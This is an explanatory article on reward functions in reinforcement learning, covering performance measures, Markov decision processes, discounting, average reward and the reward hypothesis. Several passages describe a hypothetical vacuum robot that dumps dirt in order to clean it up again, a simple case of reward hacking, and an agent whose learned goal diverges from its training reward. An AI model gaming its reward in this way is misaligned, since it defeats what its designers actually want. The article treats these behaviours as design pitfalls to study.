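# Reward functions as performance measures: stating an agent's objective through rewards and their sum

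## What a performance measure is and how a reward function states it

A reward function assigns a number to each state of an agent's environment, or to each pair of a state and an action. The sum of those numbers over a run is a score for how well the agent did. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, state most of their objectives this way. The mathematics comes from operations research in the 1950s, and economists and ecologists use the same models to describe the decisions of people and animals.

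The reward function is based on a broader idea, the performance measure, which is the outside standard someone uses to judge an agent's run through its environment. The best-known account of performance measures is in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that was first published in 1995 and is now in its fourth edition (2020).

### Judging an agent from outside

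Russell and Norvig (1995, ch. 2, *Intelligent Agents*) define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes people, robots and programs. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. The agent's actions take the environment through a series of states, and the performance measure scores that series.

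By their definition, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. A man who crossed a quiet street to greet a friend and was killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner did not act irrationally, because rationality depends on expected success.

In 1995 Russell and Norvig argue that an outsider should set the standard because some agents could not say how well they had done and others would delude themselves. They note that people in particular tend to decide, after failing to get something, that they never wanted it. The third edition's version of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, adds that the measure must score states of the environment, not states of the agent. Otherwise an agent could become perfectly rational simply by believing that its performance was perfect.

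In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2020) omit that passage from their discussion of the measure. They argue instead that humans have desires of their own and machines do not, so the measure is at first in the mind of the designer or the users. This argument applies only to machines, and it raises a new difficulty because copies of one program go to many users and a designer cannot know the exact preferences of each. The book therefore allows for agents that start out uncertain about the measure and learn more about it as they go.

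Deciding what the measure should score is harder. The textbook's example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, each clean or dirty. The robot perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left or right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A plausible measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. According to a footnote in the first edition, a clever agent would then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the later editions, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and starts again.

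To fix this, Russell and Norvig suggest awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Their general rule is to base the measure on what one wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave. Here the designer wants a clean floor and expects a good cleaner to suck up dirt, so the measure should reward the clean floor. According to the 1995 footnote, one reason people settle for the worse measure is that weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

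The agent itself need not represent the measure. For example, a cleaning robot might run a program with a single rule: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square. Suppose that the measure is one point per clean square per step over 1,000 steps, that clean squares stay clean and that the robot knows the layout. No agent can then expect to do better than this program, even though nothing in it refers to points or clean floors. If the measure also subtracts a point for each move, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between two clean squares. Whether the program is rational therefore depends on the measure as much as on the program's rule.

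Other agents have an internal version of the performance measure. Russell and Norvig call this a utility function, a term from economics, and describe it as "an internalization of the performance measure". An agent that maximises its utility function is rational by the external measure if the two agree.

### From a measure to a reward function

A performance measure can score a whole history in any way, whereas a reward function scores each step and the scores are then added up. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). The notation below follows *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

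At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. One step later the agent receives a reward r, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each combination of next state and reward. The states, actions, probabilities, rewards and a way of adding up the rewards together make a Markov decision process (MDP).

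"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In an exercise for Russell and Norvig's chapter, in the online collection *Intelligent Agents*, the performance measure covers only the first T steps. The best action may then depend on how many steps have passed, so the state must include the time.

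A policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward. For a whole run of ten steps, it is R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀. If a run has no fixed end, the usual definition multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The value of a state under a policy, v(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows that policy.

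Values obey a simple rule. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Averaging over everything that could happen next turns this into the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

The second sum runs over all next states and rewards. In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect on the next step plus the discounted value it can expect of the state it reaches. There is one such equation for each state, and in a finite MDP with γ below 1 the whole set has exactly one solution. To find the best achievable values, one replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

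v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

An agent that knows v∗ can act optimally by looking only one step ahead, because v∗ already accounts for all later rewards. Computing v∗ exactly is impractical for large problems, so practical methods approximate it. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its equations for v∗ would take the fastest computers thousands of years.

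The equations also distinguish reward from value, which are easy to confuse. Reward is given for what the designer wants for its own sake, and value is how much reward is expected to follow. In chess, capturing a queen usually has high value because it tends to lead to a win. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding the capture, since the agent might then find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. Knowledge about how to win belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

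*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) formally defines this mistake. A written reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal value V∗ if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals (1 − β)r + βV∗ for some β above 0 and at most 1. The paper constructs a simple environment in which even a small β leads to severe misalignment. This example does not show that every small bonus for a useful step does harm.

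### The vacuum cleaner over ten steps

The two measures for the vacuum cleaner are both reward functions, and a short run is enough to compare them. Suppose the robot starts on a dirty square, the other square is clean, and the run lasts ten steps. Besides the actions Russell and Norvig list, the robot can dump the dirt in its bag back on the floor. Points for clean squares depend on the state of the floor at the end of each step.

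The first robot sucks up the dirt on step one and then does nothing. It collects one load, and both squares are clean at the end of all ten steps, so it earns 20 points for cleanliness. The second robot alternates between sucking up the dirt and dumping it until time runs out. It collects five loads. Both squares are clean after each of the five sucks and only one is clean after each of the five dumps, so it earns 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15 points for cleanliness. The table adds a third robot, which does nothing for five steps and then cleans.

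| Robot | One point per load of dirt | One point per clean square per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans, then stops | 1 | 20 |
| Alternates sucking and dumping | 5 | 15 |
| Waits five steps, then cleans | 1 | 15 |

The dumping robot ranks first by a wide margin when we count loads, but falls behind the tidy robot when we count clean squares. Each robot's run is the same in both columns, so the ranking changes only because the rule for giving points does.

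The Bellman equation leads to the same conclusion for a run that never ends. Let γ = 0.9, and let D be the state in which the robot stands on the dirt and C the state in which the floor is clean and the dirt is in the bag. When the reward is one point per load, sucking in D gives v∗(D) = 1 + 0.9 v∗(C). In C the robot does best to dump the dirt, because standing still would only postpone the next load. Dumping earns no immediate reward, so v∗(C) = 0.9 v∗(D). The solution is v∗(D) ≈ 5.26 and v∗(C) ≈ 4.74.

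When the reward is one point per clean square, staying put in C earns 2 on every step, so v∗(C) = 2 + 0.9 v∗(C), which gives v∗(C) = 20. The value of D is also 20, because sucking once makes the floor clean again by the end of the step. Dumping would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so a robot that maximises this reward leaves the dirt in the bag.

How much harm the worse measure does depends on what the robot can do. If the robot cannot dump dirt, counting loads gives one point to every robot that cleans up during the run, so the only flaw is that late cleaning scores as well as early cleaning. If the robot can dump dirt, the measure favours a robot that repeatedly dirties the floor and cleans it again, a simple case of what researchers call reward hacking.

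Even the better measure can give different kinds of behavior the same score. In the table's last two rows, a robot that keeps undoing its work and one that merely starts late both score 15. Russell and Norvig make the same point about average cleanliness: an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can have the same average as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. They call the choice between the two a deep philosophical question and leave it to the reader. Anyone who cares about the difference has to include it in the rewards or stop using the plain sum. The "reward hypothesis" addresses whether a summed reward can express every goal.

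### Three roles for one function

The ten-step comparison used each reward function to score a run after it ended. A reward function can also be the signal an agent learns from, and people often take it to describe what the agent is trying to achieve. The textbook MDP uses one symbol for all three, but the performance measure, the learning signal and the agent's goal can differ, and much of the trouble with written rewards arises when they do.

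The designer's measure of success comes before any reward the agent receives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences by a function r∗. Because these preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, the agent optimises a proxy, r̂, that only approximates r∗. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise separates a designer who has a goal in mind from the agent meant to pursue it, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may see crumbs under the sofa that its sensors miss.

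The training signal is the feedback the learner receives. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, a component called the critic compares the agent's results with a fixed performance standard and sends its evaluation to the part of the agent that learns. Percepts alone are not enough, because a chess program that receives a percept showing it has checkmated its opponent still needs a standard by which checkmate is good. Russell and Norvig place that standard outside the agent because the agent must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

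Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment in the same place for a similar reason. A robot's or an animal's rewards presumably arise inside its body, but they count as part of the environment because they define the task and the agent must not be able to change them at will. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, since the boundary marks the limit of its control, not of its knowledge. In the theory, the agent is unable to change its rewards at will by definition, but someone building a physical machine has to ensure this.

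Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that an agent can do better on the designer's measure when it is trained on a different reward. They simulated a creature on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Their measure, which they called fitness, rose by one for every step on which the creature was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They let the creature learn from each function over a lifetime of 75,000 steps and compared the resulting fitness.

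Many of these reward functions produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for not being hungry. All those that beat the fitness-based rewards penalised thirst during hunger. Results peaked when this penalty, the difference between the two hungry rewards, was 0.04. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that fitness suffered.

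The advantage applies to a learner with limited experience. Given unlimited time, the learning algorithm in the experiment converges on the best policy for whatever reward it receives, but an agent that has only one lifetime to learn benefits from a hint about water in its reward. A designer can therefore have good reason to train an agent on a reward that differs from the performance measure, as long as the measure is still used to judge the result.

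The remaining role of a reward function is to state the goal that the agent itself pursues. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* introduces reward as a channel that signals how good the agent's current situation is, and stipulates that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. This is a sound way to set up a theory, but it is easy to mistake the definition for evidence of what goal a particular trained system pursues.

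*Reward Function Design* describes one way an agent's goal can diverge from its reward function. A common type of learning agent judges its plans by a value function learned from past rewards, not by the reward function itself. Training pushes the learned value function towards the true one, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. *Two notions of a goal* describes a related worry: training is an optimisation process that may produce a second optimiser inside the agent, typically with a different criterion of success. Suppose a vacuum robot has trained only in rooms where the dirt lay on the doormat. It may have learned to seek dirt or to seek doormats. Either would earn the same rewards in those rooms, so its owner could find out which it had learned only by trying it in a room with dirt somewhere else.

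## How rewards are added up over time

A reward function gives each step a number, but comparing two runs also requires a rule for adding the numbers up. The three vacuum robots from the ten-step comparison show how much the rule matters. Suppose they still earn one point per clean square per step, but their runs never end. The robot that cleans and then stops earns 2 on every step. The one that alternates between sucking and dumping earns 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. The one that starts late earns 1 on each of the first five steps and 2 on every later step.

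| Robot | Total of the first ten steps | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | Long-run average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans, then stops | 20 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Alternates sucking and dumping | 15 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Waits five steps, then cleans | 15 | 15.9 | 2.1 | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the late starter scores slightly higher than the alternating robot, although the two tie on the ten-step total. With a discount factor of 0.5, the late starter scores much lower, because the first three steps carry almost nine-tenths of the weight. Under the long-run average, the late starter scores the same as the robot that cleaned at once, because five poor steps don't affect the average over an endless run.

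### Totals, discounted sums and averages

The finite-horizon total adds up the rewards of a fixed number of steps, N:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

This is finite as long as each reward is, and it leaves out everything that happens after step N.

A plain total can also work without a deadline if every run eventually ends. Russell and Norvig's chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, from the third edition of their textbook (2010), calls a policy "proper" if it is certain to reach a terminal state, where the run stops. The expected total under a proper policy is finite. If runs can go on forever, a robot that earns 2 per step and a robot that earns 1 per step both have an infinite total, so their totals don't show that the first does better.

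The discounted sum avoids this problem by giving later rewards less weight:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If no reward is larger than R_max and γ is below 1, the sum cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ). But late rewards then count for very little, however many there are. With γ = 0.9, all the rewards after the hundredth step together have less than 0.003% of the total weight.

The average reward, often written ρ, is the long-run reward per step:

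ρ = lim (1/N) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N], as N goes to infinity

The average reward per step is finite whenever the rewards have upper and lower limits, and it gives distant rewards full weight. However, it ignores anything temporary. A robot that wastes its first million steps can have the same average as one that wastes none. Gao (2021) points out in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that the average is also zero whenever the total reward is finite. It therefore cannot rank policies in a task that ends, unless the task is treated as restarting each time.

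### The effective horizon

The weights in a discounted sum, 1 + γ + γ² + …, add up to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this number the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

γ can be read as a chance of survival or as an interest rate. Gao suggests reading γ = 0.9 as a 10% chance, at each step, of not reaching the next state. A run would then last ten steps on average, which equals the effective horizon. *Making Complex Decisions* gives the interest rate as (1/γ) − 1, which is about 11% per step for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99.

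The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. A robot that acts 20 times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of five seconds. If an engineer speeds up the controller to 100 actions a second without changing γ, the horizon shrinks to one second. Keeping it at five seconds requires γ = 0.998.

It is tempting to think of a higher γ as a more patient version of the same objective, but raising γ can reverse a choice and then reverse it back. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which an agent stands at a fork. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. Their discounted values are

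left = 10

right = 0 + 50γ − 50γ²

Setting the two equal gives γ = (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.28 and 0.72. The right branch is worth more only between those values, and its advantage is greatest at γ = 0.5, where the branch is worth 12.5. Below 0.28, discounting shrinks the gain of 50 so much that less than 10 remains after subtracting the later loss. Above 0.72, the loss of 50 counts for almost as much as the gain. In between, the agent chooses a branch with an undiscounted total of 0 over one with a total of 10, because the loss comes one step later than the gain.

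The other rules also lead to different choices at the fork. A finite-horizon agent goes left if it counts one step, right if it counts two, and left if it counts three. If nothing happens after the fork, both branches have an average reward of 0.

Samiei and colleagues also describe a fork with only one reversal. The left branch again gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch leads to a jackpot worth 200γ⁴, so the right branch is better for every γ above about 0.47. Subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right branch's gives a loss followed by a gain in this fork, and a loss, a gain and another loss in the first. The number of reversals cannot exceed the number of sign changes in this sequence. Investors face the same problem with a mine that costs money to open and again to clean up, which can be worth digging at a moderate interest rate but not at a high or low one.

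### When discounted and average reward agree

Multiplying a discounted sum by (1 − γ) turns it into a weighted average, because the weights then add up to 1. As γ rises towards 1, the weights become more even and the result approaches the long-run average.

For the robot that earns one point per load of dirt, the best achievable value with γ = 0.9 was 5.26 when the dirt was on the floor and 4.74 when it was in the bag. Multiplying these values by 1 − γ, which is 0.1, gives 0.526 and 0.474. Both are close to the robot's long-run average of 0.5 points per step, since it collects a load every two steps. With γ = 0.99, the scaled values are 0.5025 and 0.4975, which are even closer to the average.

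Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, use a lemma that limits the gap:

|(1 − γ)v∗(s) − ρ∗| ≤ (1 − γ) × span

Here ρ∗ is the best achievable average. The span is the largest advantage, in total reward, that one starting state can have over another when the agent acts to get the best average. For the dirt-collecting robot, the span is half a load, so by the lemma the gap is at most 0.05 at γ = 0.9. The actual gap is 0.026. The lemma applies only if the best average is the same from every starting state. This rules out traps, which are low-reward states that the agent can never leave.

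How high γ must be depends on the environment. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) say in *EVAL* that the effective horizon has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes before the starting state no longer affects which states the agent is likely to be in. They also say that the mixing time under the best policy is hard to estimate, even for someone who knows all the transition probabilities.

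The robot that cleans at once and the one that waits five steps have the same average reward in the limit, though the first is plainly better. Blackwell optimality breaks such ties. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some threshold below 1 such that, for every γ between the threshold and 1, no policy does better from any state. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists in every MDP with finitely many states and actions.

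A Blackwell-optimal policy always achieves the best average, but a policy with the best average is not always Blackwell optimal. At the first fork, both branches have the same average, but only going left is Blackwell optimal, because it is better for every γ above about 0.72. The theorem does not give a single value of γ that is high enough for every task. For example, if the choice is between 1 point now and 2 points after 1,000 steps, waiting is better only when γ is above 0.9993.

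### Which changes to the rewards are harmless

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies, because every total, discounted sum and average is multiplied by that number too. This is guaranteed only if the multiplication covers everything the agent maximises. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour, and doubling the task's rewards without doubling that bonus can change which policy is best.

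Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change how policies rank in some tasks, but it can in others. In an endless discounted task, it adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. It also adds the same amount to every policy's average reward (c) or total over a fixed N steps (Nc). But if the agent can affect when a run ends, the amount added depends on the run's length. A run of T steps gains cT without discounting, or c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with it, so a positive constant favours long runs and a negative one short runs. The designer can cancel this effect by treating the end as a state that gives a reward of c at every step forever.

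A small grid world in *Making Complex Decisions* shows how strong the effect can be. The grid has four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second column of the middle row. The agent starts at the bottom left. The top right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square directly below it is an exit with a reward of −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. All the other squares give the same reward, r, and the score is the plain sum of the rewards. With r = −0.04, an agent that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

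For any fixed policy that eventually reaches an exit, the expected score is

(chance of the good exit − chance of the bad exit) + r × (expected number of steps)

The score is therefore a linear function of r, and its slope is the expected number of steps. *Exercise 17.7* in AIMA-exercises gives this linearity as a hint for finding every value of r at which the best policy changes. As r rises, the best policy changes to ones that keep the agent in the grid longer. The table lists the ranges printed in the textbook's third edition and its main example, r = −0.04.

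| Reward per step, r | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from the square where the shortcut begins |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

Solving the Bellman equations for this grid gives values closer to −1.65 and −0.45 for the first two thresholds, but the order of the policies is the same. The chapter mentions six other policies that are best for other values of r.

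Under the cautious policy for r just below 0, an agent in the square to the left of the bad exit pushes left into the wall, away from the exit. It usually stays put but sometimes slips up or down, and it can never slip into the exit. Each failed push lowers the total reward only slightly, so the agent can keep pushing until it slips.

Raising the reward per step, r, by only 0.08, from −0.04 to +0.04, turns an agent that seeks the good exit into one that avoids both exits. Also adding 0.08 to the exit rewards would make no difference, since every finished run includes exactly one exit reward.

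The best policy here also depends on how rewards are added up. With discounting, staying in the grid forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers it to the good exit only if r is above 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, the reward per step must be above 0.01, not just above 0. A deadline also matters. An agent in the third square of the bottom row with three steps left has to go straight up past the bad exit to have any chance of reaching the good one. With 100 steps left, it has time to go left and take the safe route.

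A discount can also encourage an agent to reach its goal quickly, as a negative step reward does. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) gives the example of an agent that earns +1 for reaching a goal and nothing on the way. Without discounting, the agent has no reason to hurry, because a late arrival earns as much as an early one. Discounting lowers the value of the goal reward with every wasted step.

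Discounting and step penalties can lead to different behavior, however. In the grid world, a large enough step penalty makes even the bad exit worth taking, but discounting alone with r = 0 never does, because wandering forever is worth 0.

### Experiments with average reward

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the agent's policy or its value estimates, most algorithms maximise a discounted sum, and γ = 0.99 is a common setting. Average-reward algorithms dispense with γ. They keep an estimate of the average reward and subtract it from each reward received, so the values stay finite even if the run never ends. The corresponding Bellman equation is

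ρ∗ + v(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + v(s′) ]

In this equation, v(s) measures how good state s is relative to other states. Adding the same number to every v(s) leaves the equation true, so only the differences between these values matter.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, adapted soft actor-critic, a popular discounted algorithm, to the average-reward objective. They tested algorithms on tasks in which an agent learns to move a simulated body. In one of these tasks, Swimmer, the original algorithm scored poorly with γ = 0.99, whereas average-reward algorithms did well. The original could also solve the task with careful tuning of γ, but its score depended heavily on the exact value. Their average-reward version also beat the original in the other tasks where they compared the two.

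Adamczyk and colleagues scored each agent by its undiscounted total reward per episode, averaged over ten episodes. This score was close to what the average-reward algorithm optimized, but not to what the discounted algorithm optimized. The results are therefore good evidence that a discounted sum with γ = 0.99 can be a poor stand-in for a long-run total, but not evidence that average-reward algorithms would do better on a task scored by a discounted sum.

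Average reward also requires choosing a penalty in tasks where episodes can end. Some of the simulated bodies can fall over, which ends the episode, but the average-reward objective assumes that the run continues. The usual solution is to treat the restart as part of the run and penalize the agent for it. Earlier researchers used a fixed penalty of 100 points. Adamczyk and colleagues instead set it at ten times the average of recent rewards, and they consider the best choice an open question. The penalty affects what the agent learns, as a constant does in the grid world, because the agent's actions help determine how often episodes end.

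Adamczyk and colleagues tested *EVAL*, a different average-reward algorithm, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained agents for 5,000 steps, with episodes of at most 500 steps, and then raised the episode limit to 100,000 steps. The average-reward agent consistently kept the pole up until the limit, but an agent trained with discounted soft Q-learning rarely came close. By the time they submitted the paper, the average-reward agent had balanced the pole for 10 billion steps.

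The difference is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the discount. The discounted agent used γ = 0.98, a value tuned for this task, and the two algorithms also differ in other ways. The Swimmer result is more informative about γ because it includes the same discounted algorithm at several values.

### Does the discount factor belong to the task?

Researchers use the discount factor γ in two ways. It can be part of the task, so that changing it changes what counts as doing well. It can also be a computational convenience, adjusted until the agent learns well, like the size of a neural network.

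The argument for treating γ as part of the task is that delay matters in some situations. For example, money earns interest, and a machine that may break down at any step may never collect a later reward. Certain axioms about preferences also lead to a discount. Zhao holds that γ should ideally come from the task because its value reflects the objective. He adds that researchers who train neural networks often lower γ to make learning more stable, even when the objective has no discount, which makes it less clear whether γ belongs to the task or to the learning method.

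Adamczyk and colleagues, by contrast, call discounting a "crutch" for improving long-term average performance, which is what researchers usually report. They also cite a 2019 paper in which Abhishek Naik and colleagues argue that discounted reinforcement learning is not a well-defined optimisation problem.

Discounted values rank policies separately for each starting state, and these rankings can disagree. A small finite MDP always has a policy that is best from every state, but an agent with a limited neural network may be unable to represent it. The agent must then choose between policies that do well from different states, and someone has to decide how much each state counts before those policies can be ranked.

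A natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The discounted score then ranks policies exactly as the average reward does, whatever the value of γ. If the starting state has this distribution, so does every later state, so the expected reward is ρ on every step and the discounted score is ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1 − γ). The argument is weaker when the task fixes where runs start, as in the fork and the grid world, because γ can then change which policy is best.

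Discounting has practical advantages. When γ is below 1, each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the error in the value estimates by at least a factor of γ, which is not guaranteed for average reward. Hong and Tewari aim for a high average reward, but their algorithm solves a discounted problem with a carefully chosen γ. A higher γ makes the discounted problem a closer approximation of the average-reward problem but requires more computation.

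Samiei and colleagues show how much the best γ can vary when success is measured without discounting. In their foraging task, an agent collected 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and about 32 steps when they were more scattered. In another task with four rooms and a jackpot that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

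They then built an agent that learns values for several discount factors at once, as well as how much weight to give each factor in each state. They trained these weights with γ = 1, so the individual discount factors are used to get a high undiscounted return. The agent usually gave more weight to suitable horizons in the foraging task, but in the four-room task it gave more weight to unsuitable ones in five of the runs. It still collected the jackpot in every run.

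Much of the disagreement goes away once the designer specifies how the finished agent will be judged. If the performance measure is a discounted sum, such as the present value of a stream of payments, then γ is part of the task and should not be tuned to get better results. If the measure is a total or an average, γ is only part of the training signal. That signal can differ from the measure because the difference may help a limited learner, just as the simulated creature's reward for drinking could differ from its fitness.

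Forgetting which case applies can lead to the wrong behavior. In the fork example, a designer who cares about the undiscounted total but trains with γ = 0.5 will get an agent that goes right and scores 0 instead of 10. The agent's discounted return will look good, so the designer will notice the mistake only by checking the undiscounted total.

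## When preferences amount to a summed reward

Before choosing how to add up rewards, a designer has to express the goal as rewards. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that this is always possible. According to his reward hypothesis, we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, where the reward at each step is a single number.

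Reward in this sense differs from pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later goal. Sutton meant the hypothesis to organise thinking about goals, but *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that researchers often take it for granted.

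Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) states that it is true if a goal is just a policy that picks one action in each state, because the designer can give +1 when the agent takes the prescribed action and −1 when it takes any other. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, and the policy alone doesn't show which mistakes are worse than others.

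In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences also cover lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several histories. The environment determines which histories can occur, but it is not part of the goal.

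### Four axioms and a utility for every history

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that someone's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of a number exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner is comparing ways her evening could go.

The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, she cannot treat a run that cleans the floor but frightens the cat as incomparable to one that leaves the floor dirty and the cat calm. This is a substantial demand, since some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure.

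Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If she prefers a floor cleaned before dinner to one cleaned after dinner, and one cleaned after dinner to one that stays dirty, she must prefer the first to the last.

Independence concerns lotteries that share a possible outcome. Since she prefers an early clean to a late one, she must also prefer a coin flip between an early clean and a breakdown to one between a late clean and a breakdown. If the coin lands on the breakdown, her choice makes no difference, and otherwise the first flip gives her the run she prefers. The same must hold however the coin is weighted. Early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern found this axiom implausible.

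Continuity means that, for some probability p, she is indifferent between a late clean for certain and a gamble that gives an early clean with probability p and a dirty floor otherwise. Suppose her p is 0.7.

Preferences obey all four axioms exactly when they rank every lottery by the expected value of some utility function, u. The break-even points are enough to construct u. If the dirty floor has a utility of 0 and the early clean a utility of 1, the late clean has a utility of 0.7, so the owner prefers it to an even chance of the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 20 for the dirty floor, 90 for the late clean and 120 for the early clean would represent the same preferences.

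### Why the hypothesis is trivially true if rewards can depend on the past

When the outcomes are whole histories, the four axioms give each history a utility. To turn these utilities into rewards, let the reward for a step t after a history h be the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Over three steps the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε)

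Here ε is the empty history. The intermediate terms cancel, so if we set u(ε) to 0, the rewards sum to the utility of the history, whatever its length. As Bowling and his co-authors point out, the four axioms therefore make the hypothesis trivially true if a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose the owner gives a run a utility of 5 if the robot cleans the kitchen and then the bathroom, and 0 otherwise. The reward for cleaning the bathroom is therefore 5 if the robot has already cleaned the kitchen and 0 if it hasn't. The latest step alone doesn't determine the reward, so computing it requires a record of earlier steps.

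Computing such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past. The vacuum robot in the two-square world has four possible percepts and four actions, which makes 16 combinations per step and about 1.1 trillion sequences of ten steps. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step and can be specified with 16 numbers, so it is useful to know when one is enough.

### The fifth axiom

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* answers this question with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step, meaning an observation and an action, and let tA be the lottery A with that step put in front. The axiom holds if each step t has a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, that makes the person indifferent between two gambles, whatever A and B are:

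- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

By the first four axioms, indifference means equal expected utility. Multiplying both expected utilities by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(tA) + γ(t)u(B) = u(tB) + γ(t)u(A)

which rearranges to

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

In words, putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). Now let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

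u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation: a reward for the next step plus a discounted value for the rest. Applying it repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

The argument also works in reverse. If utilities have this form, then u(tA) − γ(t)u(A) and u(tB) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), and rearranging leads back to the two gambles. Together, the two directions give the Markov reward theorem: preferences obey all five axioms exactly when they can be represented by a Markov reward with a discount that may vary from step to step.

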